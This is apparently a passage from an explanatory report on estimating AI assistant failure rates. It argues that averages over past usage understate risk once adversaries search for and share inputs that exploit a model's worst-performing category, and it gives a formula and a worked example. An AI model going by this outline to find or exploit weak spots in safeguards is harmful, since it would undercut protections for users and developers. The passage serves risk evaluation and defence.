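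### When users respond to the system

All these methods assume that the system's failures do not affect what people write. Even ordinary use gives reason to doubt this. Multimedia requests to ChatGPT jumped in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features, then settled at a higher level than before. Chatterji and colleagues also found that users who joined at the same time sent more messages over time, which they attribute partly to better models and partly to users discovering new uses. A count of last year's inputs would not include requests that people make only because this year's model can handle them.

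People who want the system to fail violate the assumption entirely. They try different inputs, keep those that work and may share them. The evolutionary search in *STELLAR* is a crude version of this process, and its tests failed more than twice as often as those chosen by the best competing method. Jones and colleagues say they studied only adversaries who do not adapt and left adaptive ones to later work.

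A small group can have a large effect on the overall rate. Suppose a share a of all inputs comes from people who have found the bin with the highest failure rate, while everyone else behaves as before. The sum of each bin's exposure times its failure rate, which gave the overall rate for driving, becomes

R = (1 − a) Σ e_b × p_b + a × max p_b.

An assistant might fail on 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs overall but on half the inputs in one obscure bin. Ordinary users reach that bin only once in ten million inputs, so it adds almost nothing to the overall rate. If people who deliberately target the bin start sending 1 in 10,000 of all inputs, they add 5 failures per 100,000 inputs, and the overall rate becomes six times what it was. Usage data from before they found the bin would not have shown this risk. Once the developer fixes that bin, those people can look for the next worst one.

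For deliberate misuse, a developer should report the highest failure rate that testers found and how hard they looked, because an average over past use does not show what people will try next. The refill assistant's ordering tool provides some protection by rejecting unauthorised quantities, whatever the customer writes. The pharmacy can test that limit without knowing how often people will try to get round it.
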